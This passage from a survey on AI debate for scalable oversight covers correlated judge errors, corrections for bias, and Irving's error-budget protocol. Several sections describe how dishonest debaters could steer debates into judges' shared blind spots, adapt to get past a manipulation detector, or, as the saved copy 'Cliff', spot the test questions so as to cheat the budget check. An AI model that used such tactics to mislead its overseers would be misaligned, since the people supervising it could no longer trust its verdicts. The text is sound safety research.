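These comparisons measure average accuracy on questions that were not chosen to fool the judge, so their apparent support for using the best single judge may not carry over to debate. A debater trained against one judge has to learn only that judge's weaknesses. Even a panel worth two votes could make the debater's task harder, provided that its members' weaknesses differ on the questions the debater can reach.

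Judges built in different ways can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They took 84 of each decision model's most confident errors and checked three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the first decision model's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never did significantly better than the best single judge.

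Some of these errors may be disputes about the right standard. Where several people had rated an item, they disagreed with one another on 62 of the first model's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. Either way, the decision models had the highest confidence in these verdicts, so weighting votes by confidence would have made the shared mistakes count for more.

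People's errors may overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three tests, more than any number of the AI judges could reach at their measured correlations. However, the "correct" answer on these tests was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so the tests can't detect mistakes that most people share, which are the human errors that matter most in debate.

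### Estimating correlation on questions with known answers

To estimate the correlation for a new panel, a designer needs questions with a ground truth that doesn't come from similar judges. Every member judges the same debates, alone and before any discussion. The designer writes 1 for each wrong verdict and 0 for each right one, and then compares the members two at a time. If two judges have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and are both wrong on a share *b* of the questions, the correlation between their errors is

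ρ = (*b* − *e*₁*e*₂) / √[*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)].

Suppose two judges are each wrong in 40 of 200 debates, and both are wrong in 20 of the same debates. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about eight. Here *b* is 0.10 and *e*₁*e*₂ is 0.04, so the correlation is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. If that were the average over all pairs in a panel of nine, the panel would be equivalent to 2.25 independent votes. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the debates shows how precise the estimate is. With 1,000 questions, Kohli got a range of 2.07 to 2.31 votes for the nine models.

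Among the nine models, the correlation between two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so some replacements would add much more than others. But if a designer tries many combinations and keeps the one with the lowest correlation, that low correlation will be partly luck, so the designer should test the chosen panel on new questions. *SLMJury* points to another limit: choosing judges with complementary errors requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, which nobody knows once the panel is in use.

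A correlation can also predict a panel's accuracy, given one more assumption about how errors vary from question to question. Yang and colleagues assumed that each question has its own probability of a correct vote, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). For repeated votes by one model, their predictions were always within two percentage points of the panel's actual accuracy, while predictions that treated the votes as independent were typically off by eight or nine points.

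Those predictions apply to the mix of questions used to measure the correlation, but debaters can change that mix. Suppose that nine judges share a blind spot, 10 of 1,000 test questions that they all get wrong, and that each errs independently on 10% of the rest. The measured correlation is 0.08, so the panel counts as 5.4 independent votes, and its majority is wrong on about 1.1% of the test. If debaters learn to bring half of all debates into the blind spot, the correlation for the same judges rises to 0.82, the panel counts as 1.2 independent votes, and its majority is wrong in half the debates.

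If every debate fell in the blind spot, all nine judges would always be wrong. Their errors would not vary, so the correlation formula would give zero divided by zero. Even when the correlation is defined, an average over the whole test can hide a small category in which every judge fails. A designer should therefore also record how often most of the panel is wrong on each kind of question.

*JuryProbe* (2026) looks for such failures in AI panels by introducing errors into factual claims and checking which ones the judges miss together. It then sends approvals that look risky to be checked against sources. When the judges are known to share a weakness on a kind of claim, their agreement on such a claim becomes a reason to check it further. But the errors researchers think to introduce may differ from the ones a debater would find.

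An experiment that rewarded debaters for winning with false answers on questions they chose, and recorded how often the judges failed together, would give a more relevant estimate. The estimate would need updating as debaters improved, because judges who err independently against one debater may share a weakness that a later debater finds.

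## Correcting biases that are already known

A designer who knows that speaking order or jargon sways the judge can try to correct for it. Researchers have tested several simple remedies, but mostly on AI judges or on people checking a single answer, so there is little evidence about people judging full debates.

### Swapping the speaking order

If a judge favours the first or second speaker, assigning the order at random stops either side from benefiting over many debates. The designer doesn't need to know which position the judge favours, which is useful because it varies. The open-source AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested preferred the argument shown first, while earlier work had found a preference for the second speaker.

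Randomizing the order doesn't make any single verdict more reliable. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders to judges they had told to hold the correct general belief.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after, correct side first | Right after, correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

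Gemma was right 62% of the time on average across the two orders, so it did worse with debate than without. A designer could instead accept a verdict only when the judge reaches it in both orders. At least 85% of Gemma's accepted verdicts would then be right, but between 66% and 76% of debates would end undecided, depending on how its errors in the two orders overlap. The rule also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs, because the trusting judge, who believes outdated documentation, gives the same wrong verdict in either order.

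Judging every debate twice, with the order swapped, doubles the work of judging. With human judges, the second reading needs a different person, because the first judge will remember the debate, and two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to order. If the debaters take turns, the second speaker is replying to the first, so swapping them means running a new debate, which may go differently. *When Order Matters* (2026) found that when a strong AI model discussed a question with two weaker ones, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate if it spoke first rather than last.

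Some debates hardly need to be judged in both orders. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), AI models debated whether documents were relevant to search queries, and swapping the order left 654 of 676 labels unchanged. The other 22 changed in both directions. The comparison covered only cases where the models reached a consensus, which were probably easier. Even so, it makes sense to measure the order effect on a sample of debates before collecting two judgments for every debate.

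### Equalising length

An equal word limit stops a debater from winning just by writing more. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of longer speeches, but not whether a word limit would remove the advantage of length.

A length limit can hurt the honest side more than the dishonest one. A coder needs only a few words to claim that the payment library rounds correctly. To refute this, the reviewer may have to explain that the documentation describes a newer version, show which version the program uses, and say how the two differ. Limiting each side's total words, instead of the length of each speech, would let the reviewer save words for this point. An equal limit doesn't stop a debater from padding a weak case to fill the space.

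### Hiding which answer the AI favours

People tend to defer to an AI's answer when they know what it is. The best evidence on how hiding the answer helps comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study. The researchers asked people recruited online to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate, after an AI fact-checker had examined each one. They focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least sure about, where it was right 60.5% of the time, and varied how much of its work people saw.

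| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Seeing only the evidence helped people when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, so hiding them loses that extra help. But when the AI was wrong, adding them misled people, even though the researchers had warned them in several places that the AI's work could be misleading.

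Another group saw two full cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This one-turn debate didn't mislead people when the AI was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. Overall, people who saw it were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the evidence (p = 0.003). Neither side could answer the other, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates, but it suggests giving judges direct access to the debaters' sources.

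In a debate, hiding the AI's preference means not telling the judge how the model answers when asked directly, which doesn't help if the judge can guess. Showing the judge both sides reduces the preference's influence but doesn't remove it. In the preliminary study by Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model multiplied people's odds on its preferred answer by about five on average, but by only about three among people who had first read arguments for both answers. However, the second group's stated confidence was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 (lower is better), because the model was right on three questions in four and deferring to it usually led to the correct answer.

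### Checklists, warnings and training

Liu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a checklist that asks judges to rate each side's evidence, logic and replies before choosing a winner. They cite research on courtroom judges by Guthrie and colleagues, and report that structured procedures of this kind have made different judges' decisions vary less. But decisions can vary less without being less biased. A checklist that leads nine judges to reason in the same way could remove their individual mistakes while leaving the shared ones, or even make more of their mistakes shared.

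Scoring guides for AI judges have a similar problem, because a guide that makes a judge better at predicting human ratings will also make it better at reproducing human biases. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes work by Hashemi and colleagues in which calibrated guides halved the error in predicting human ratings.

The detective debates suggest that a checklist might include looking for physical evidence. Judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. But physical evidence may have pointed to the culprit more clearly in the easier stories. A dishonest debater who knew that judges were looking for physical evidence could also build a false case around it.

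The main study by Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing a checklist. It gave some people a list of research suggestions, which didn't improve accuracy overall. The same model wrote both the list and the answer people were checking. When that answer was wrong, experts thought at least one suggestion was likely to help, though often fewer than half were. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse (72% versus 74%, p = 0.027), but the second wave showed no such difference. In the preliminary study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus also had no significant effect, but the bonus depended on how well an AI did when it copied their questioning, not on their own accuracy.

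Practice seems to help more. Jain and colleagues drew again from the same pool of fact-checkers after the checkers had gained experience, and unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The study had no unpractised comparison group, and better checkers may have been more likely to return. Among the practised checkers, seeing the AI's evidence no longer helped, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate (p = 0.004). A remedy that works on new judges therefore needs retesting as they improve.

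Judges may keep a particular bias even as their general skill improves. Liu and colleagues gave every judge a practice round with immediate feedback, and the manipulations still worked. They also cite evidence that professional judges are prone to anchoring.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares warning an AI judge about a specific bias with having it reconsider after reading a critique written by another model or by the judge itself. In the paper's new tests of formatting and confident wording, the wrong answer is polished or confident and the right one is plain or hesitant. A judge that learned to reject every polished answer would do well on these tests but would treat polished honest arguments unfairly. A fair test also needs cases where the right answer is the polished or confident one.

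### Objections from the opponent and withheld questions

In a debate, the opponent can point out manipulation. This works best when the judge can check the complaint. If a debater misstates its opponent's claim, the opponent can quote the original. If a technical phrase adds nothing, the opponent can restate the sentence without it and ask what is missing. It is harder to show that the judge has given too much weight to the first facts mentioned.

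There is little evidence on how well such objections work. In the detective debates, judges who spotted the manipulated side chose it less often, but no opponent had pointed it out. Objections also use up words, and a dishonest debater can make false ones. If judges punished every accused debater, both sides would do best to accuse each other constantly. Even a justified accusation doesn't settle the debate, because someone defending a true answer can also use pointless jargon. The judge should discount the manipulative passage and decide based on the rest.

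If the judge is known to get a kind of question wrong, the designer can withhold those questions from the judge. Sometimes the designer can substitute another question, such as what the running program displays. If no substitute exists, the designer needs a rule for debates that reach a withheld question. Declaring a draw lets a losing debater avoid defeat by steering the debate to such a question. Ruling against whoever made the disputed claim makes a true claim lose if nothing else supports it.

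Another option is to send each question to whichever judge, human or AI, is likely to be better at it. Jain and colleagues accepted an AI fact-checker's rating when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of people. This was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. Giving people the AI's evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. About 85% of sentences needed no human verdict. However, this fact-checker wasn't competing in a debate. If a debater could make it confident in a wrong rating, that rating would be accepted without going to the human judges.

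### A third agent that flags manipulation

An untested proposal, posted on a forum in 2025, would add a third AI to monitor the two debaters. One debater argues without manipulation, while the other is trained on data from psychology experiments and may use techniques such as framing (presenting the same facts in a more favourable light). The third AI is trained on the same data and scores each claim for how likely it is to exploit a bias. It looks for features such as absolutist language and weights them using psychological research. If the score passes a threshold, the system either blocks the claim or shows it to the judge with a warning and asks for a second assessment.

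The judge also rates the truth of each claim, which lets researchers calculate

*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A judge who accepts 84% of true claims and 16% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 2. One who accepts 84% of both is merely agreeable and has a *d*′ of 0. This separates the ability to tell truth from falsehood from a general willingness to believe things. But the trusting judge would score well across all software questions despite always being wrong about outdated documentation, so researchers would need to calculate *d*′ separately for each kind of claim.

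The proposal includes the caveat that an agent trained on psychology experiments might not recognise manipulation in free-form arguments. Training the manipulative debater and the detector on the same data is also a problem, because the detector may learn to catch that debater but miss others.

How much a detector helps depends on whether debaters adapt to it. Suppose the dishonest side manipulates all of 1,000 debates, and each manipulation shifts the verdict by 8.6 percentage points, the average that Liu and colleagues measured. That produces 86 extra wrong verdicts. A detector that catches 80% of the manipulations and fully cancels their effect would reduce this to about 17. If the debater then learns to use only forms that the detector misses, and these work equally well, the number returns to 86.

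False alarms cause additional wrong verdicts in either case. Suppose the honest debater needs a long explanation or technical terms in 300 of the debates, and the detector wrongly blocks 10% of these passages. If losing such a passage lowers the honest debater's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, the 30 false alarms cause 12 more wrong verdicts.

| | Wrong verdicts from manipulation | Wrong verdicts from false alarms | Total |
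|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Detector, debater doesn't adapt | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Detector, debater adapts | 86 | 12 | 98 |

With these numbers, a detector that removes most of the harm in a first test makes things slightly worse once the debater adapts. It would still be worth having if the undetected forms were weaker, with a shift below about 7.4 points. To find out, researchers would have to train debaters against the detector and measure the remaining shift, because the catch rate on familiar manipulations doesn't measure the strength of the undetected ones. Showing a warning instead of blocking the passage should make false alarms less harmful, but judges may ignore some correct warnings.

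### Modelling the judge's errors

Another approach is to leave the debate unchanged and correct the verdict afterwards. Liu and colleagues fitted a model in which a manipulation multiplied the odds of a verdict for the manipulated side by about 1.4. If 52% of a large panel sided with a debater who used jargon, dividing the odds by 1.4 would lower that debater's share to 44% and reverse the verdict. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of 1.4, and it would wrongly penalise a debater who needed to use technical terms.

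Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a more general method, modeling what the person giving feedback believes has happened. They motivate it with an early experiment by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was grasping it. The reward teaches the robot to hover there if we take it at face value. If we know that the person thought the hand was grasping the ball, we can infer from the same reward that people value grasping.

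In simplified notation, each feature of the behaviour has a value *v* to the person, and

rating = *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + …

actual value = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *b* is how strongly the person believes a feature is present, and *a* is how strongly it is actually present. Suppose the features are grasping and hovering. If someone mistakes hovering for grasping and gives a rating of 1, the designer can infer that grasping is worth 1. If the same person gives a rating of 0 to another video in which the hand is obviously hovering, the designer can infer that hovering is worth 0 and correct the first rating from 1 to 0.

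This depends on having the second video. If the camera angle always made hovering look like grasping, the value of hovering could not be inferred from any rating. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no such ambiguity. A model is guaranteed to be complete if the beliefs people form across everything they see can be combined to reproduce every mix of features that can really occur. People can make mistakes under this condition, but they must sometimes recognise each kind of problem.

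Nobody can list all the features people care about, so Lang and Forré also show that an approximate model can work. It must itself be complete and able to represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from two versions of a large AI model. One version would supply the real features, and the other would imitate the person's understanding. The second could perhaps be an earlier, less capable version or one instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. The designer would learn the values from the second version and apply them to the first. They call the imitation step the most speculative part of the proposal, and they ran no experiments.

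The method works better for learning what people want than for settling facts, because the correction needs *a*, an accurate account of what happened. In a debate about whether the payment library rounds correctly, that account would already contain the answer, so the debate would be unnecessary.

### Why verdicts alone don't reveal biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's biases can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so no number of verdicts is enough by itself to reveal a judge's biases. They describe a person as a set of goals *R* and a planner *p*, which turns goals into behaviour *p*(*R*) and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goals, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from those goals, such as one that ignores the goals and always produces the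 same behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a judge's verdicts doesn't reveal what the judge wants. Someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes, and the two descriptions are about equally complex. The trusting judge is a less extreme example. The verdicts fit both a person who wants the truth but trusts documentation too much and a person who wants to reward agreement with the documentation and makes no mistakes. More verdicts of the same kind can't distinguish the two, so the designer has to assume something about what the judge is trying to do.

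If we assume the judge is trying to pick the correct answer, any consistent departure from the truth on questions with known answers is an error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried a similar approach with simulated agents in a small grid. The agents had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. A neural network learned how an agent planned from tasks where the researchers knew its goals, then inferred its goals on new tasks. In another version, the researchers knew none of the goals and assumed only that the agent was close to optimal.

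Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

Assuming the wrong bias can do harm. In one example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly assumes the student puts short-term pleasure first might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

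Shah and colleagues also had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. To correct verdicts in a debate, a designer would have to assume that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on questions nobody can check as on checkable ones. Debaters would look for cases where that assumption fails, because they would gain most from arguments on which the model of the judge was wrong.

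## Designing a debate that tolerates errors in unknown places

A designer can correct only the biases that someone has found. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposed changing the rules of debate to deal with the rest. The designer needs to know that the judge doesn't get too many questions wrong, but doesn't need to know which ones.

### The error budget and Bob's rewriting rule

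Irving starts from a computation that would be safe if the judge made no mistakes, or only random ones. The release example fits this description because it fails only through the trusting judge's answer about the payment library. Irving then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε, the error budget, of questions drawn from a reference distribution μ, which determines how much each question counts. If 1,000 questions are equally likely and ε is 1%, the judge may be wrong on any ten of them, including the ten that would most help a dishonest debater.

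In the new game, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob chooses a classifier R, which sorts questions into marked ones (R(*x*) = 1) and unmarked ones (R(*x*) = 0), subject to the condition

Pr<sub>*x*∼μ</sub>[R(*x*) = 1] ≤ ε.

When the debate calls for the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace that answer with any other without proving that the judge was wrong. The judge's answers to all other questions stand.

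Suppose Alice's claim is false. A judge who was always right would reject it, so she can win only through the judge's mistakes. The judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions, and Bob may mark that same share, so he can mark every question the judge gets wrong, fill in the right answers, and get the verdict a faultless judge would give. In the release example, the reviewer, as Bob, would change the judge's "yes" about the payment library to "no", and the coder's false claim would lose.

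Bob never has to talk the judge out of a mistaken belief, which debate usually failed to do with the most confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

But Bob may be the dishonest debater, in which case he will use his marks to overturn correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every set of changes within the budget, so she loses even with a true claim if such changes can defeat each argument for it.

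A verdict against Alice therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. Wrongly rejecting the claim that a program is safe to release wastes time and money, but wrongly rejecting the claim that it has a dangerous flaw could be disastrous. So the designer should have Alice defend whichever answer would be more dangerous to accept by mistake. The designer could also hold two debates, with Alice defending "safe" in one and "unsafe" in the other, and report uncertainty if she loses both. Irving has described the aim similarly, saying that the protocol should detect when some choice of errors within the budget could flip the answer, and report uncertainty. If Alice won both debates, either the judge must have exceeded the budget or a debater must have played badly.

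### How much support a true claim needs

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally likely questions, an ε of 1% lets Bob rewrite ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of five leaf questions that all need the answer "yes", Bob can defeat it by rewriting just one.

Now suppose her claim follows if most of 21 separate leaf questions have the answer "yes", and the judge answers "yes" to all 21. Bob can change ten of those answers and 11 will still be "yes", so he would need to change an eleventh to remove the majority.

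Alice can repair the chain of five by supporting each link with its own 21 questions, 105 in total. Even if Bob uses all ten rewrites on one link, he can't break it. Each link needs 21 questions however long the chain is, because Bob gets only ten rewrites for the whole argument.

These figures are for a judge who answers Alice's questions correctly. If the judge is instead wrong on ten of them, a dishonest Bob can overturn ten more, leaving Alice with only one of her 21 votes. To be sure of winning with a true claim, she needs an argument that survives the loss of 20 votes, twice the budget, which means a majority over 41 questions.

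| Error budget ε | Answers Bob may rewrite | Questions Alice needs if the judge gets them all right | Questions she needs whatever the judge gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 | 41 |
| 5% | 50 | 101 | 201 |
| 10% | 100 | 201 | 401 |

At 25%, the last column would be 1,001, which exceeds the total number of questions. The trusting judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 software questions, which already requires the bottom row. The rule is therefore practical only for leaf questions that people nearly always answer correctly.

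Alice can also protect herself with separate lines of argument. Suppose she has 11 chains of five questions each, no two chains share a question, and the judge is right about every question. If she sees Bob's ten marks before choosing how to argue, she can always defend an unmarked chain, because each mark spoils at most one.

Unlike the votes over evidence in prover-estimator debate, this rule doesn't require errors to be independent. If one false belief makes the judge wrong on ten questions, all ten fit within the budget and Bob can repair them. But the budget has to cover every error the belief causes. Suppose Alice asks the same question about the library in 21 wordings and the trusting judge gets every one wrong. Bob can repair only ten, so the false claim wins. The designer's assumption of a 1% error rate is at fault here rather than the rule, since 21 errors in 1,000 is more than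 1%.

Some arguments lack this redundancy. A claim about what most published studies found can rest on many separate questions, but a mathematical proof fails if one line is wrong. If the proof is formal, a computer can check its lines, and they use none of the budget because the judge isn't asked about them.

### Choosing the reference distribution

A question's probability under μ determines how much of the budget Bob uses by marking it. Irving considers two candidates for μ. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the induced distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

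People's accuracy on ordinary questions is the easier of the two to believe in, but debate can shift the mix. If training makes no question more than *k* times as common as it is under μ, then

judge's error rate in debates ≤ *k*ε.

If ε is 0.1% and *k* is 10, the judge is wrong on at most 1% of the questions in debates. If *k* is 1,000, the limit is 100%, so the assumption about ordinary questions alone doesn't limit the judge's errors. Debaters can easily make *k* that large, because most specific questions are very rare in ordinary life.

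Before publishing the proposal, Irving described roughly this goal: a protocol that reports uncertainty when the questions debaters produce are too unlike the natural ones. The protocol would succeed only if debaters could do useful work while staying close to questions people answer reliably.

A designer can always sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions they ask, whereas there may be no complete record of the natural distribution. But sampling the questions doesn't supply the right answers, so the judge's accuracy on them remains an assumption. This assumption is less safe than the same one about the natural distribution, because a dishonest debater has reason to steer towards the judge's mistakes. The induced distribution also changes during training, and it changes again when the designer introduces Bob's rule, because Alice starts to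 look for arguments with more support.

Both candidates assume each question has a fixed chance of error. A commenter on the post, Roger Dearnaley, objected that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated. He added that manipulation produces errors in a particular direction, while some of the other causes produce mostly random ones. The designer could allow for this by counting everything the judge reads as part of the question. "Does the library round correctly?" after three paragraphs of persuasive jargon would then be a different question from the same words alone, with its own place in μ. The designer would also need to know how accurate people are on the manipulated version.

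### Cliff, a saved copy of Bob

With 1,000 questions, Bob can write down which ten he marks. But real debates can raise any question that can be put into words, and a full list of marks would be far too long to write or check. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff, and ask Cliff about one question at a time.

1. Alice and Bob receive the question for debate.
2. The designer saves Bob's state at that moment as Cliff.
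3. The designer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to mark each one, to check that Cliff marks no more than a share ε.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for the judge, Cliff decides whether it is marked, and if so, Bob sets the answer.

Cliff restarts from the saved state for every question, so he can't change his marks to suit the debate. Alice and Bob come after Cliff and can predict what he will do. The third step takes little effort because no person has to answer the sampled questions. If Cliff marks 1% of questions, he would mark about 100 out of 10,000 samples, give or take 10, so a rate of 1.5% would be noticeable.

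The idea comes from cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues devised to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting ambiguity. In one of their physics debates, a block of ice with an air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. This debater uses whichever meaning of "the iceberg" the opponent isn't attacking. If it means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but the total amount displaced by the ice and air needn't rise. If it means the ice and air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount they displace doesn't rise.

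Under cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved just after the original statement. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack. If it gives one meaning consistently, the opponent attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge a contradiction.

A dishonest debater therefore has to decide the details of the whole argument in advance, including those that never appear in the debate. In theory, cross-examination expands the problems that debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle from PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, where a solution may be exponentially long. Bob's classifier is also enormous, and asking Cliff about individual questions uses the same trick.

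Irving's main concern is that Cliff must work out a great deal before the debate begins. An honest Bob debating the payment library can concentrate on the judge's beliefs about that library, but Cliff has to be ready for every question Alice might raise. Building Cliff gradually, as the debate moves from larger claims to smaller ones, might help, but the branches of an argument can overlap. Suppose Bob divides ten marks equally between refunds and passwords. A question about which server version is installed may matter to both, so a mark made for one branch also changes the other. Irving didn't see how to divide the marks in such cases.

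The theorem-like result about which arguments win also assumes unlimited debaters. Real debaters can use only sets of marks they can describe efficiently. A set such as "questions where the documentation is out of date" might qualify, while a hundred unrelated facts that the judge has misremembered might not. Bob couldn't repair those errors, but Alice would also find them hard to exploit. Irving's intuition was that something meaningful would still hold for limited debaters, but he wasn't confident.

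Cliff may also be able to tell the designer's test questions from real ones, in which case he could mark few of the tests and then mark freely in the debate. With a natural μ, he might not even need to cheat. If leaf questions from debates have a distinctive style that is rare in ordinary life, he could mark every question in that style and stay within the budget.

Barnes and colleagues found another problem with cross-examination. It rewards debaters for being unpredictable to their opponent, who is a copy of them, while agreeing with other copies of themselves. They thought this game had no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to abandon) and that training might therefore be unstable. Cliff could bring back the same conflict, since a dishonest Bob does better if Alice can't predict the marks.

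Trials with human debaters can only approximate a saved copy. Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room, later reads only the early part of the debate, and then answers questions, but they hadn't tested this. UK AISI lists testing cross-examination with humans as an open problem and notes that more recent human debate experiments haven't used it.

### How to set the budget without ground truth

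In the comments on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. But researchers need correct answers to measure how often the judge is wrong, and for many important questions they have no source of them.

Irving gave two replies. The first is to compare an ordinary judge with a team of experts who have plenty of time. Where the experts are more accurate, researchers can draw questions from μ and see how often the two disagree. If they found no disagreement on 300 questions, they could be 95% confident that the judge and the experts disagree on fewer than 1% of such questions. Irving cautioned that this requires knowing μ, which is hard.

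The comparison also misses any mistake that the experts share with the judge. It works best for errors caused by haste or lack of knowledge, and worst for errors caused by a common human bias or a whole field's mistaken assumptions. The resulting figure is better read as a minimum for ε than as a safe setting.

The second reply is to set ε as high as useful work allows. The designer picks a task, such as AI safety research, raises ε until the system stops making progress, and then lowers it a little. Irving acknowledged that this option "isn't amazing", but expected to need it for many safety settings that reduce what a system can do.

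This procedure finds the largest budget that still allows useful work, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate. Suppose useful work stops at a budget of 2% and the designer settles on 1.8%. The protection holds if the judge is wrong on 1% of questions, but if the rate is 3%, Alice can win with false claims that rely on more mistakes than Bob can repair, and the tuning would not reveal this.

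Tuning ε is particularly hard in AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the field contains many tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed and errors go undetected. The people tuning ε would have to judge whether the research was making progress, and convincing but wrong results could mislead them. A low ε might then look more productive than it is. Tuning is safer where failure eventually becomes obvious, as when a program crashes.

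### Marking only the answers that matter

Dai also asked what kinds of question have an argument that survives an ε share of errors, and offered an analogy that suggests there may be few. In the analogy, the judge is replaced with a perfect oracle for the halting problem, which reports whether any program will eventually stop. No ordinary algorithm can do this for every program. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, T, stops, and μ gives equal weight to all programs up to some size.

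Alice wants to ask the oracle about T. Bob marks T and every other program whose behaviour would settle the question. These are a tiny fraction of all programs, so he stays well within his budget. Unless Alice can prove the answer without the oracle, she loses, even though the oracle is never wrong.

Human questions can have the same structure. Suppose μ covers a million equally likely software questions, 1,000 about each of 1,000 programs. With ε at 1%, Bob may mark 10,000 questions. In a debate about one program, he needs only 1,000 of those marks to cover every question about it. Redundancy doesn't help Alice, because Bob can change every piece of evidence about that program.

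Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose the classifier after seeing the question under debate. Bob does in the version with Cliff, because the designer saves the copy after the question arrives. Irving's reply in that exchange dealt only with how to set ε.

The attack would be weaker if Bob had to fix his marks before learning which program the debate is about. An honest Bob could still mark all the judge's mistakes, because there are at most 10,000 of them, so false claims would still lose. A dishonest Bob would have to spread his marks across programs. If each true claim rests on a majority of 201 questions about its program, and the judge answers all of them correctly, Bob needs 101 marks to defeat one claim and can defeat at most 99 of the 1,000. But Cliff's job would be much harder, because Cliff would have to anticipate the judge's mistakes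 about every program at once.

Another way to limit Bob is to calculate the budget as a share of only the questions relevant to the claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use such a condition in *How to Avoid Debate*, though for a system with one AI and no opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the answers it receives never changes its result. For a computation that uses the answers to 1,000 questions about one program, 1% is ten answers, so Alice's majority over 21 is safe again.

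In one protocol, the AI first commits to a complete record of the questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint, which prevents later changes. It then proves that this record leads to the claimed result. The person checking opens entries at random and compares them with the judge's answers. If more than 1% of the entries are false, 300 checks would miss all of them at most about 5% of the time. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

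Here an entry is "false" if it differs from what the judge would say, so the protocol doesn't correct the judge directly. The computation can still tolerate the judge's mistakes if the designer allows for them. If it tolerates errors in 2% of entries, the designer could allow 1% for the judge's mistakes and 1% for false entries that the checks miss. An honest AI could then record the answers the judge would give, mistakes included, and the result would still be right.

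Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people, but neither method removes a shared error.

The narrower budget also requires a stronger assumption about the judge. With a million questions, the designer assumes that the judge is right on 99% of questions about software in general. With 1,000, the designer assumes that the judge is right on 99% of the questions about each individual program. If stale documentation misleads the judge on 21 questions about one library, the judge's accuracy across the million hardly changes, but it falls below 99% for any program whose 1,000 questions include those 21. Narrowing μ therefore makes true claims easier to defend but the assumption about the judge harder to believe.

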